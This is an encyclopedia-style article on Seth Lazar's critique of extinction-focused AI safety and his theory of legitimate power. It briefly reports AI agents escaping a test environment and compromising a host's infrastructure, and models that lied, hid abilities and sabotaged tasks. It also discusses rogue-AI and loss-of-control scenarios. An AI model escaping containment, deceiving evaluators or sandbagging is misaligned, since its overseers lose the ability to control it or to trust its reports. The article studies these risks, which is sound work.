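# Seth Lazar on existential risk and AI safety, 2023 to 2026

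## Lazar's political philosophy and the extinction debate of 2023

Seth Lazar is a political philosopher who writes about artificial intelligence (AI), especially the power that companies and governments gain over people by running parts of social life through software. Since May 2023, when Lazar co-wrote an essay on the subject, Lazar has criticised efforts to put human extinction at the centre of AI safety. Lazar has never dismissed the danger of large-scale disaster from AI, and said in a 2026 talk that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across most cognitive tasks, might kill everyone. The criticism rests on a theory of power that Lazar had largely worked out before newspapers covered the argument over extinction.

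### From the ethics of war to the politics of computing

Lazar first worked on war, writing an Oxford doctorate on war and associative duties (the special duties people owe to those they are close to) and then a book, *Sparing Civilians* (2016). Lazar's *Curriculum Vitae* also lists many papers on risk, including work on killing under uncertainty and on how to weigh small risks to many people. Lazar did most of this work at the Australian National University in Canberra, and led a project there called Humanising Machine Intelligence from 2018 to 2021. In April 2022 Lazar launched the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory Lab, or MINT Lab, where philosophers and computer scientists study AI together.

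In Imbue's 2024 podcast interview *Seth Lazar, Australian National University*, Lazar explained his turn to political philosophy by saying that machine learning does more to extend the reach of people who already hold power than anything since the invention of law.

Lazar gave the Tanner Lectures on AI and Human Values at Stanford in 2023, and has since turned them into a book, *The Algorithmic City*, under contract with Oxford University Press. A paper from the lectures, "Governing the Algorithmic City", came out in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* in 2025. In it, Lazar draws on the American philosopher John Dewey's idea that a new technology can change the form of political life, and argues that computing has done this, much as industrialisation did. Lazar has since moved to the School of Government and Policy at Johns Hopkins University. Lazar's lab dates its move to January 2025, while Lazar's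 CV dates the professorship to 2026. The lab also still lists a chair at the Australian National University. Lazar was also a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, one of the companies whose power is at issue, part-time for six months in 2025.

### Power, and what it takes to justify it

In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) says that Alice has power over Bob when she can significantly affect his interests, his options, or his beliefs and desires, and he cannot do the same to her. "Automatic authorities" are automated systems that now give some people this kind of power over others by largely determining what those others may know, what they may have and what they can choose. Governments use them to allocate visas and welfare, lenders to decide who gets credit, and search companies to decide which page about vaccination appears first.

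Such power varies in degree (how much Alice can do to Bob), in scope (how much of his life she can reach) and in concentration (how many people like Bob she has power over). Lazar thinks AI raises all three. One example is COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Before such software, people could influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions only through legislatures and courts. Northpointe's chief executive can do it by telling engineers to prefer one definition of fairness to another. The effects on individuals need not be large. A platform that shifts each voter by a fraction of a per cent has hardly any power over any one of them, but it may still decide who wins in an evenly divided electorate.

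This power often amounts to governing. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) defines governing as settling on, implementing and enforcing the norms that determine how an institution works. A tax office does this, and so does a social media company that polices speech.

Lazar argues that anyone who governs in this way has to justify what they use the power for, how they use it, and why they are entitled to use it at all. Suppose engineers at a company that ranks posts for several hundred million people retune the ranking so that users see less false medical advice. If the change works, and people end up better informed with nobody worse off, the company does well on the first of these.

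The company does badly on the "how". Nobody outside it knows the rule, which it can change overnight without notice. A user whose posts sink to the bottom of everyone's feed may never learn that this has happened or why, and has no independent body to appeal to. Lazar's model is the rule of law, under which those in power follow rules that everyone can know in advance, treat like cases alike, hear appeals, and can be removed from office for persistent misconduct. The company does no better on the "who", because a few executives and engineers are setting terms on which the members of a whole society talk to each other, and those members never authorised them to.

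Lazar appeals to three democratic values to explain why this matters even if the results are good. The first is individual freedom. Users are safe from bad treatment only as long as the company chooses to treat them well, and Lazar cites the 2022 change of leadership at Twitter to show how fast the intentions behind a platform can change. The second is equality, because the company has power over its users that they do not have over it, whether it treats them well or badly. The third is collective self-determination, a people's ability to shape the terms of its shared life, which it lacks if somebody else has set those terms, however wisely.

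Lazar accepts that a good enough result can outweigh these objections, but only where no less objectionable means would do about as well. Even then, something regrettable remains, which Lazar calls a "moral residue". The better course is to remove the objections by limiting the power and giving it to people who have a right to it.

Lazar's real example of this kind comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Health authorities wanted phone apps that could trace an infected person's contacts. To work properly on most phones, the apps had to use a Bluetooth protocol from Google and Apple. The two companies had chosen a decentralised design that protected privacy but could not feed into manual contact tracing. Lazar sets aside whether they struck the right balance. He objects that two companies made a choice between privacy and public health that the public health authorities of democratic states should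 have made.

People must also be able to find out whether those who govern them meet these standards. Lazar imagines a town that picks 100 litter constables at random, tells only the constables, and keeps no record. Residents who are stopped have no way to tell a real constable from an impostor, so Lazar concludes that the town's attempt to give the constables authority fails. A secret ranking formula leaves users in much the same position.

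Richard Arneson, whom Lazar cites as an opponent, defends a purely instrumental account of democratic legitimacy, in which only results count. Someone with that view can accept Lazar's worry about the next owner, which concerns future results, but the rest of Lazar's case depends on equality and self-government mattering in themselves. Lazar thinks they do, and that democratic institutions are part of what equality and self-government consist in, as well as a way to get them. A reader who values these only for their effects will find little to object to in a platform that is well run and sure to stay that way. Lazar also allows that the "how" and the "who" matter much less where the stakes are low or nobody is governing anybody.

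Lazar's papers use "procedural legitimacy" only for how power is exercised, and "proper authority" for who exercises it. In the wider debate, it is simpler to use *legitimacy* for both. Power is then legitimate when the right people exercise it through proper procedures, whatever the results.

### The terms of the debate

*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The idea owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition covers both outcomes. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) quote it in *Beyond the robot apocalypse*. The plainest case would be an AI system that escaped human control and killed everyone, but a world in which people survived with no prospect of ever governing themselves again could also count.

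A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of harm on the scale of a whole society or larger, though the harm may fall well short of ending humanity. In a 2025 paper, MINT Lab doctoral student Tim Dubber and Lazar gave the example of military AI agents that carry out cyberattacks autonomously, which they regard as a threat to critical infrastructure around the world. If such agents brought down a country's power grid for months, a great many people could die, but humanity's long-term future might be largely unchanged.

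*Technical alignment* is research on making AI systems act as intended, or in line with chosen values, by changing the systems themselves. One example is OpenAI training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests. Lazar adds that this training also governs the chatbot's users, because the company decides what they may do with it and applies its vague terms of service automatically, with no appeal.

Researchers who take a *sociotechnical approach* study a system's risks together with the people, companies and institutions that build, use and govern it. In *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Rismani, Henne and colleagues (2023) describe harms that arise from the interplay between technologies and social and cultural dynamics. With COMPAS, an engineer might test whether the scores are accurate. A sociotechnical researcher would also ask why a court bought the program, what judges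 do when they see a high score, and how a defendant can challenge a score produced by a company's secret formula.

### The spring of 2023

OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023, and public argument about AI intensified within weeks. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Elon Musk; and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures.

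The letter's signatories worried about propaganda, lost jobs and "nonhuman minds" that might replace humanity. They wanted new regulators, outside audits and legal liability for harm. They also wrote that decisions about these risks must not fall to "unelected tech leaders", a concern close to Lazar's question about who exercises power.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released the second document, the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The organisers kept it short so that people who took the most severe risks seriously could say so and see how many others did. It did not demand a pause or any other measure.

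The statement's signatories drew as much attention as its wording. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of deep learning, both signed, as did the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that there were more than 350 signatories on the day of its release. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leaders from Meta had signed. In it, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that governments and industry had to deal with misuse and misinformation now and "also" confront the threat to human existence.

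Many researchers who studied the harms of existing AI were unhappy with all this. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known critique of large language models that the pause letter cited in support. They replied to the letter within days, and Techdirt's *It's Good That AI Tech Bros Are Thinking About What Could Go Wrong* quotes their reply at length. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" had overshadowed them. They wanted people to look at harms already under way: companies exploiting workers and taking data, synthetic media spreading, and power concentrating in a few hands. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that "ignoring active harms right now is a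 privilege that some of us don't have."

The complaint grew sharper after the extinction statement. A Scientific American article argued that the real threat from AI was wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care, rather than an imagined power to wipe out humanity.

Two camps seemed to form. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, call them "Ethics" and "Alignment", and warn that their descriptions of both are caricatures. The Ethics camp sees harms to real people, with social causes, and fears that talk of extinction draws money and political attention away from those harms. The Alignment camp thinks that AI may soon be powerful enough to escape control, and that nobody has a method for making sure its goals fit with human ones. To them, working only on present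 harms is like rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic. They also complain that their critics call them alarmists or a religion instead of answering their argument.

Bristow and colleagues suggest that the two sides differ most over how likely AI is to escape human control. Spending on that risk is wasteful if the chance is close to nil, but very little else matters as much if the chance is substantial. The sides also differ in their values, since one gives priority to people who are already badly off and the other tends to count everyone, including future generations. There is also dispute over whether attention to one set of risks takes anything away from the other.

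The overlap in signatures supports the warning about caricature. In June 2023 the executive committee of FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, issued its own statement. It pointed to biased algorithms that deny people health care and to language models that worsen manipulation and misinformation, and urged policymakers to use the tools researchers already had. VentureBeat contrasted the statement's focus on current harms with the two earlier documents. Gebru signed it, but so did Andrew Critch, Roman Yampolskiy and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had all signed the pause letter, and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who had signed the statement on extinction.

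Lazar was one of the five members of that committee, and by then had already answered the extinction statement in the co-written essay.

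## The 2023 case against making extinction a global priority

Lazar wrote *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* with Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who studies AI's effects on society. It came out on 30 May 2023, the same day as the extinction statement. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) accept that the year's leap in capabilities may have made it more likely that a future AI system will go rogue and wipe out humanity. They want extreme risks to be part of the public conversation, and they favour precautions against dangers that have not yet appeared. But they deny that extinction from AI belongs among the global priorities, a label they reserve for humanity's most important and urgent problems. They think other AI risks are as important and much more urgent.

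This disagreement is partly about wording, because the statement called reducing the risk of extinction "a" priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. Someone could sign that while thinking that surveillance or discrimination deserved just as much effort.

The rest is about how the risks compare, and the essay's argument here is thin because Lazar and colleagues give no probability of their own. A one per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Anyone who thinks other AI risks are as important needs either a much lower probability than that or a reason not to rank risks by expected deaths. The essay gives no such reason, although some exist, such as distrust of probabilities with no track record.

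Defenders of the statement replied that extinction is final, while societies can recover from inequality or concentrated power. But a dictatorship that used AI to make itself impossible to overthrow would also be permanent, and would count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition.

### Rogue humans and rogue AI

Lazar and colleagues think people should worry about humans using AI to cause harm before they worry about AI acting on its own, which is what the phrase "risk from AI" suggests. To cause an engineered pandemic, for example, a rogue system would have to form the aim, design the pathogen, get it made and avoid being stopped, all without willing help. A person who already has the aim and some laboratory skill needs AI only for the parts they cannot do. So a system far too weak to carry out the whole plan may be strong enough to help someone else do it. Since some people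 will always be negligent, reckless or malicious enough to cause such harm, it is more likely to come from a "rogue human" than from a rogue system, and to come sooner.

The premise about capabilities is plausible. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites researchers who showed that an AI system for designing medicines could just as easily generate thousands of potential chemical weapons.

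The argument counts less clearly against the statement, which referred to extinction "from AI" without specifying a rogue machine. Swoboda and colleagues describe two main routes to extinction, one of which is accidents and misuse. If misuse could kill everyone, the argument implies that extinction from AI is more likely and closer. The argument does count against a safety programme that studies only rogue systems.

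A danger does not go away because another one arrives first. Swoboda and colleagues do not discuss Lazar's essay by name, but they examine a related but stronger argument. On this argument, AI threatens humanity only through human failings such as carelessness, selfishness and poor judgement, so work on those failings leaves little need to study AI takeover. They reply that several research groups could each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous together. A defender could call that a failure to coordinate, but counting every example as a human failing makes the claim true by definition and useless for deciding what to work on. Swoboda and colleagues add that with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain, people may get only one chance to respond correctly. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which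 published the pause letter, so the paper does not come from a neutral party.

Small-scale cases of AI acting outside its bounds have meanwhile occurred without the worst kinds of misuse happening first. LawAI (2026), a research institute on AI law, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a closed test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

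### Should the signatories have shut down their data centres?

If a global priority has to be urgent, it matters whether the signatories believed that existing AI systems, or the next ones, might kill everyone. Lazar and colleagues write that if they did, the company heads among them should immediately shut down their data centres and hand everything over to national governments, and the researchers should call for these systems to be eliminated rather than try to make them safe. Because the signatories were not doing this, Lazar and colleagues infer that most of them thought the danger was some way off, in which case it was less urgent than they implied.

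Defenders of the statement replied that no company can solve the problem by stopping alone. They compared it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. If one cautious lab closes, the others carry on, and the lead passes to people who worry less. They argued that governments have to solve the problem together, perhaps through a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

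This explains why a worried lab might keep going, but every lab can give the same excuse, including one that only wants to win. A company that cannot safely stop alone can still campaign for a rule requiring every company to stop. Swoboda and colleagues point out that no lab joined the six-month pause proposed in 2023, when generative AI still involved relatively little money. They see little reason to expect more restraint when more is at stake.

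The dilemma also leaves out the possibility that a danger is years away but preparing for it is already urgent, because the preparations take a long time. A city that expects a great flood in twenty years, and needs fifteen to build a barrier, should start soon even though nobody has to evacuate today. Hassabis was then predicting AGI within a decade, and Hinton within twenty years. Both could consistently believe that GPT-4 was not going to kill everyone and that the safety work was urgent. If some company heads were hypocrites, that is weak evidence about the size of the risk.

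### Present harms and the question of distraction

If the danger does depend on a scientific advance that nobody can foresee, Lazar and colleagues think present harms should come first. In their view, AI was already doing concentrated harm, was sure to make inequality worse, and would help power-hungry governments and unscrupulous companies undermine freedom. People could address these harms without waiting for the advance, and doing so would build institutions able to take on new risks as researchers learned more about them. They also ask why anyone should trust a society to handle future AI if it will not do the hard work on the AI it already has. MINT Lab's *Response to Statement on Existential Risk* makes the stronger claim that working on the better-understood risks of actual systems is the best way to avoid existential risk itself.

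The supposition is a guess about what most signatories believed. It is also a weak reason for delay, because an unpredictable advance might come next year. By September 2026 at least one signatory saw no sign of a wait. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing at a drastic pace since roughly that summer.

The point about institutions is stronger. An agency that can inspect a hiring algorithm and force its maker to hand over documents already has some of the staff and legal powers it would need to deal with a more dangerous system. But the overlap is partial. Swoboda and colleagues mention removing biased and toxic material from training data, which may help with present harms but do nothing to prevent extinction.

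How much the order of priorities matters depends partly on whether attention to extinction draws attention away from present harms. Many critics said in 2023 that it did. The essay makes the milder claim that extreme risks should not "dominate" the conversation, and in 2025 Lazar rejected outright the complaint that extinction risk is a distraction.

Swoboda and colleagues break the complaint into four supposed effects of talk about existential risk: more hype and investment, executives dominating policy debates, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians legislating for systems that do not exist yet. For each, they ask whether it happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation.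 In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. They conclude that the complaint is largely unsupported, but accept that some trade-offs are real.

The figures they lean on come mostly from 2023, and the pattern is mixed in places:

- **Policy.** President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. At Britain's AI Safety Summit a few days later, however, three of the four roundtables on risk were about subjects connected with extinction.
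- **Money.** In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant had been $570,000 over five.
- **Followers.** Prominent critics of existing AI gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after the spring of 2023 as before it.
- **Searches.** In a statistical model of Google searches from January 2022 onwards, a rise of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 in interest in copyright, and a rise of 0.3 in interest in the Algorithmic Justice League. Most of the other effects were too small to tell apart from zero.

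Similarly, concern about climate change might have crowded out concern about air pollution. It is hard to say whether it did. Pollution has fallen in rich countries, but it might have fallen anyway.

This is weak evidence. The search model assumes that no unmeasured cause drives both kinds of interest, foundations plan their grants many months ahead, and the figures cover less than a year after the extinction debate became prominent. Interest in all AI topics was also rising fast, so present harms could have gained attention in 2023 and still received less than they would have without that debate. Still, the figures make it unlikely that worry about extinction caused concern for present harms to collapse.

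### Asking whether to build it at all

One of the essay's arguments does not depend on a forecast. Lazar and colleagues write that the future of AI is within people's collective control, perhaps more so than the future of pandemics, nuclear war or climate change. They therefore argue that someone should ask whether a democratic majority anywhere supports creating a "god-like AI" before anyone consults the public on the rules for one. This closely fits Lazar's account of legitimacy. A company that built a perfectly safe superintelligence would still have settled everybody's future without any authority to do so.

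People who fear extinction can agree with this, and the signatories of the pause letter had said something similar. The difficulty is with "collective control", because a majority in one country cannot bind developers in another. Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that people would recognise a dangerous system before building it, since models have gained abilities nobody predicted and developers understand little of how the models work internally.

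The argument is also hard to reconcile with the essay's complaint about alarming the public with "ambiguous projections". Voters deciding whether to allow a technology need to hear the worst it might do, and in this case the people who can tell them are uncertain.

### Power and the company heads

The essay's harshest passage is about the industry leaders who signed. Lazar and colleagues say that, historically, the greatest risks of technology have come from people who control it and use it to accumulate power and wealth. The heads of the AI companies were best placed to do that, and were proposing rules that would strengthen their position further. The essay links to a report of Altman's suggestion that a government agency should license AI companies. Lazar and colleagues warn against people who want to "profit from bringing the people fire, and be trusted as the firefighters."

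Many of the replies were about motive. Hinton had left Google to speak freely. Bengio and Russell had nothing obvious to gain, and the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg had written a doctoral thesis on superintelligence before the company existed. Chief executives do not usually advertise a product by warning that it could kill everyone. Swoboda and colleagues add that the tobacco and energy industries typically downplayed the risks of their products.

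But a rule can entrench a company even if the person who proposed it was sincere. A licence that requires a team of lawyers and a year of testing is a nuisance to OpenAI but may put a start-up out of business. However, an agency that grants licences can also refuse them, and Lazar and colleagues do not explain why the companies would end up with more power rather than less. The outcome depends on what the rule costs, whom it covers and who drafts it. The one-sentence statement contained no rules to examine, but by 2026 the companies had proposed some.

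### The 2026 dispute over slowing down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Over nine hours that day, the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. In November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators working inside the labs, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and pacing of the most advanced models generally. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that Amodei suggested giving the government the power to block training or releases.

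David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan obvious "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets rules that suit itself. He argued that it would impose fixed costs that big labs can absorb but the many makers of small custom models cannot. Sacks had made a similar complaint in October about a draft bill written by Anthropic. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft treats any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) as a frontier system. Sacks said it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. A fixed threshold does cover more companies as computing gets cheaper, so the objection is fair, though lawmakers could meet it by raising the threshold.

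Other parts of Amodei's proposal are hard to reconcile with regulatory capture. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, which states could exceed in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking rules for its own benefit would be more likely to ask for the opposite on both points. Lawfare had also noted that Amodei repeatedly asked for lighter burdens on smaller companies that are not at the frontier.

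OpenAI does worse on this test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a framework that OpenAI had proposed. It found that OpenAI had spelled out preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, in far more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors that the rest of the framework depended on.

Even a strict limit on the pace of AI development can help the leading company, because if every company slows down equally, the leader stays ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, supports regulation but points out that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed a slowdown. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wants regulation but would not leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI.

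Karpf and Noah are closer to the 2023 essay than Sacks is. Sacks prefers product liability to government approval, whereas Lazar and colleagues wanted new public institutions and objected to the industry's influence over them. Lazar does not appear to have commented publicly on the 2026 dispute. Someone who accepts the essay's argument could support most of Amodei's proposals but insist that someone else draft the law.

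Critics also repeated the old challenge about the data centres. When more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs asked the US government in July to support an international effort to pace AI, critics replied, according to The AI Daily Brief, that the industry could in theory stop the work itself. In September Sacks told the labs to slow down and ask for nothing in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Anthropic has slowed down a little by pushing back its release schedule and delaying its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks.

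Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also thinks it is possible to build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This is a coherent answer to the 2023 dilemma, since a danger can be near and serious but still manageable. But it leaves Anthropic to judge whether it can manage the danger. A letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) asks the labs to negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves that outsiders could verify. Such an agreement would weaken the excuse that no lab can stop alone, though the labs would still write the terms.

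## The argument that technical alignment is not enough

The May 2023 essay was about which AI risks should come first. *AI safety on whose terms?*, an editorial published in *Science* that July, criticized AI safety research itself as too narrow. Lazar wrote it with Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. They noted that many people were looking to the field of AI safety for answers about large language models, but argued that its prevailing technical agenda could not deal with the critical questions. They held that only a sociotechnical approach could truly limit the dangers of advanced AI, present or future.

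Companies and governments were setting research priorities at the time. The big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing systems, and Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on foundation models. The research institute Data & Society writes in its reading list, *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), that the editorial's unanswered questions are what accountability to demand of these companies and how to govern a technology that might transform society. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Albergotti (2024) quotes a passage that includes human rights, social justice and democracy among the things safe AI has to protect.

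Suppose a company trains a model to refuse requests for malware. An alignment researcher can test whether the model refuses, but the test does not cover who decided what counts as malware, whether the company will relax the rule when a rival releases a more helpful model, or how anyone outside the company would find out if it did.

The word "only" still goes too far if it suggests that technical work is secondary, since institutional reform can't reveal whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested. Lazar put the point more carefully that November, at a Stanford workshop that MINT Lab co-hosted. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) reports his view that the best hope is to combine deep technical work with an equally good understanding of incentives and power.

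At the same workshop, Shazeda Ahmed described an AI safety community with close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. Its members had their own forums, forecasting sites, prizes and career advice, and much of their research came from AI companies or non-profits with effective altruist funding. Ahmed thought this had made them very good at building a field. Valenzuela and Harding add that such a uniform group risks shutting other people out.

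Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued that this is a safety problem by the field's own standards. The argument adapts a mathematical result by Simon Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, and goes roughly like this:

1. A person cares about several independent things, but can give an AI system a measure of only some of them.
2. The system keeps improving its score on those, and does so by extracting value from the things it does not measure.
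3. Under mild assumptions, it eventually reaches states that are arbitrarily bad by the person's full set of values.
4. Now replace the several things with several people. If the measure omits what one of them cares about, the system does not merely fail to help that person. It makes them worse off.

A hospital scheduling system that optimizes only for costs and waiting times, for instance, would keep shortening consultations. Some of the audience doubted that the result applies to real systems, because real goals are seldom independent. If patients who feel rushed during consultations come back a week later, waiting times rise, which counts against shortening them.

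### Accidents and determined misuse

In December 2023 Lazar made a narrower argument with Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, another computer scientist, in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*. The paper discusses methods that modify the model itself, above all reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, developers collect people's judgements of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those judgements, and use its predictions to adjust the first.

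They think this worked very well for its proper purpose. GPT-3 could already write homework essays, but it also produced bigoted text unprompted, so OpenAI could hardly have offered it to the general public. Training on human feedback largely solved that problem and made ChatGPT possible. Chatbots can still produce vile text, but usually only when a user tries to get it.

People who do try to misuse AI fall into two groups. The first, such as a teenager who wants to bully a classmate, use whatever product is at hand. The company behind the product can monitor use and block accounts as well as align the model, so no single defence has to be perfect. The second group can get models without safeguards. A government can train its own, and even a scammer or terrorist group with a small budget can obtain one. Making ChatGPT refuse more reliably does not stop them. Narayanan and colleagues conclude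 that societies must prepare for a world in which unaligned models exist, and should defend likely targets, such as social media and software with security holes. For catastrophic risks, they advise against relying on model alignment at all unless there are fundamental breakthroughs.

The strength of this argument depends on how far the models attackers can get lag behind the best ones. If the most dangerous abilities exist for a year only in models that a few companies control, safeguards on those models provide a year to repair software or improve disease surveillance. The essay gives little weight to this benefit, though its own advice would take time to carry out.

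Its argument about rogue AI is weaker. In a footnote, Narayanan and colleagues repeat the May essay's point that rogue humans will come before rogue AI. Since alignment will not stop the humans, they call it "moot" whether alignment would stop a rogue system. But alignment fails against a malicious user because that user wants to remove it. The developer of a system that might go rogue wants alignment to work, so failure in the first case is little evidence of failure in the second. Rogue behaviour has also become less hypothetical. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes advanced models that lied, hid abilities and sabotaged tasks, although many of the most worrying cases come from staged experiments.

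The philosopher Inchul Yum goes further than Lazar and argues that progress on alignment probably makes the world less safe, because it gives malicious people systems that obey them. Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, disputes this. Lazar's argument requires only the milder claim that alignment does not protect against such people, and his essay calls alignment "extremely useful" for making products safe.

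### How a well-run budget could end self-government

In February 2024, Lazar considered what dangers would remain if alignment succeeded completely. *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (Lazar and Pascal 2024), written with Alex Pascal, who had worked on AI and democracy in the Biden White House, argues that even a safe, beneficial and controllable AGI would "not be enough" for democracy to be safe. An AGI better than most people at all cognitive tasks would very likely be better at governing too. Clubs, schools and government agencies would therefore have a strong incentive to hand the work of governing over to it. They would then be tempted to let it choose which jobs to do, and finally to let it set their priorities. Lazar and Pascal compare this process, in which nobody seizes power, to an absent-minded walk.

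Imagine a city council that asks an AI system to draft its annual budget. The system is accurate, explains itself honestly and has no hidden aims. In the first year, councillors compare its draft with one from their finance office and make some amendments. Audits later show that most of the amendments did harm. One, for example, saved a half-empty bus route but meant a clinic had to close early. After a few years the councillors stop amending the drafts. The finance office has little left to do, and when its best people leave, the city does not replace them. Then a flood and a pension shortfall arrive in the same month, and the council lets the system decide which to deal with first.

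After fifteen years, the council can still reject the system's budget, but nobody there could write another or tell whether the system had described the alternatives fairly. If residents want to keep an old swimming pool that the system would close, it can argue that the money would do more good elsewhere, and it may be right. In practice, they have lost the power to overrule it and the skill they would need to get that power back. Lazar had worried about this kind of loss before. His CV lists a project, begun in 2019, on whether handing moral decisions to machines leads to "moral deskilling".

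On Lazar's account of legitimacy, the good results do not settle the matter, because the wrong party is deciding.

One reply is that a system like this was never aligned. If residents value governing themselves, a system that served them would offer the council several budgets, explain what each one sacrificed, and refuse to set priorities. Hadfield-Menell's argument predicts this failure, since nobody included civic skill in what the system measured. Lazar and Pascal answer that technology alone cannot make a system controllable, because somebody has to do the controlling. A system that produces three budgets still cannot make the councillors study them. They also don't think that having one AGI supervise another would help.

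Lazar and Pascal also say that relying on people to oversee an automated task at critical moments is, in every domain, a "doomed project". That is too strong, because airlines automate most of a flight and still keep pilots able to land by making them practise in simulators. A council could likewise keep its skills by writing every third budget unaided, but it would govern a little worse in those years, and its members would have to defend that to voters. So the prediction depends on whether people will keep practising a skill they seldom need. Lazar and Pascal offer little evidence about that beyond the observation that people already defer to badly flawed software.

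Democracies also delegate a good deal already. Many let a central bank set interest rates and remain democracies. But a legislature sets the bank's aim and can change it, and plenty of economists outside the bank can say when it is wrong. The city has lost both checks. Lazar and Pascal (2024) add in *AGI and Democracy*, a revised version of the essay, that the deference might become irreversible. If it did, and spread to every government, the result would arguably be an existential catastrophe in the broad sense, caused by a system that worked as intended.

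For that reason they repeat the May 2023 essay's demand for a democratic decision before anyone builds AGI, and point to human cloning as a technology that societies have held back. Meanwhile, the AI companies were trying to give the public a say. Valenzuela and Harding describe an Anthropic project in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a model. The resulting model performed as well as one trained on the company's own principles, and showed slightly less bias. Lazar and Pascal welcome such efforts but call them democratic inputs rather than democratic control, because the company still decides where it wants input. They would add strong public oversight and a publicly funded developer to compete with the private ones.

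### Who controls an agent

In 2025 Lazar asked the same question about a much more ordinary technology: language model agents, which choose and carry out sequences of actions with tools, without step-by-step supervision. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect that agents will eventually do most of what people now do online, and ask whom such an agent will work for.

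Their answer starts from a theory of intermediaries. An intermediary can represent one side, as a lawyer does, or go between two, as a matchmaker does. It can serve its clients or itself, and it can merely pass messages along or determine what the parties are able to do. Today's platforms are go-betweens that serve themselves and determine what their users can do. The paper's example is eBay, which blocks users' attempts to exchange contact details.

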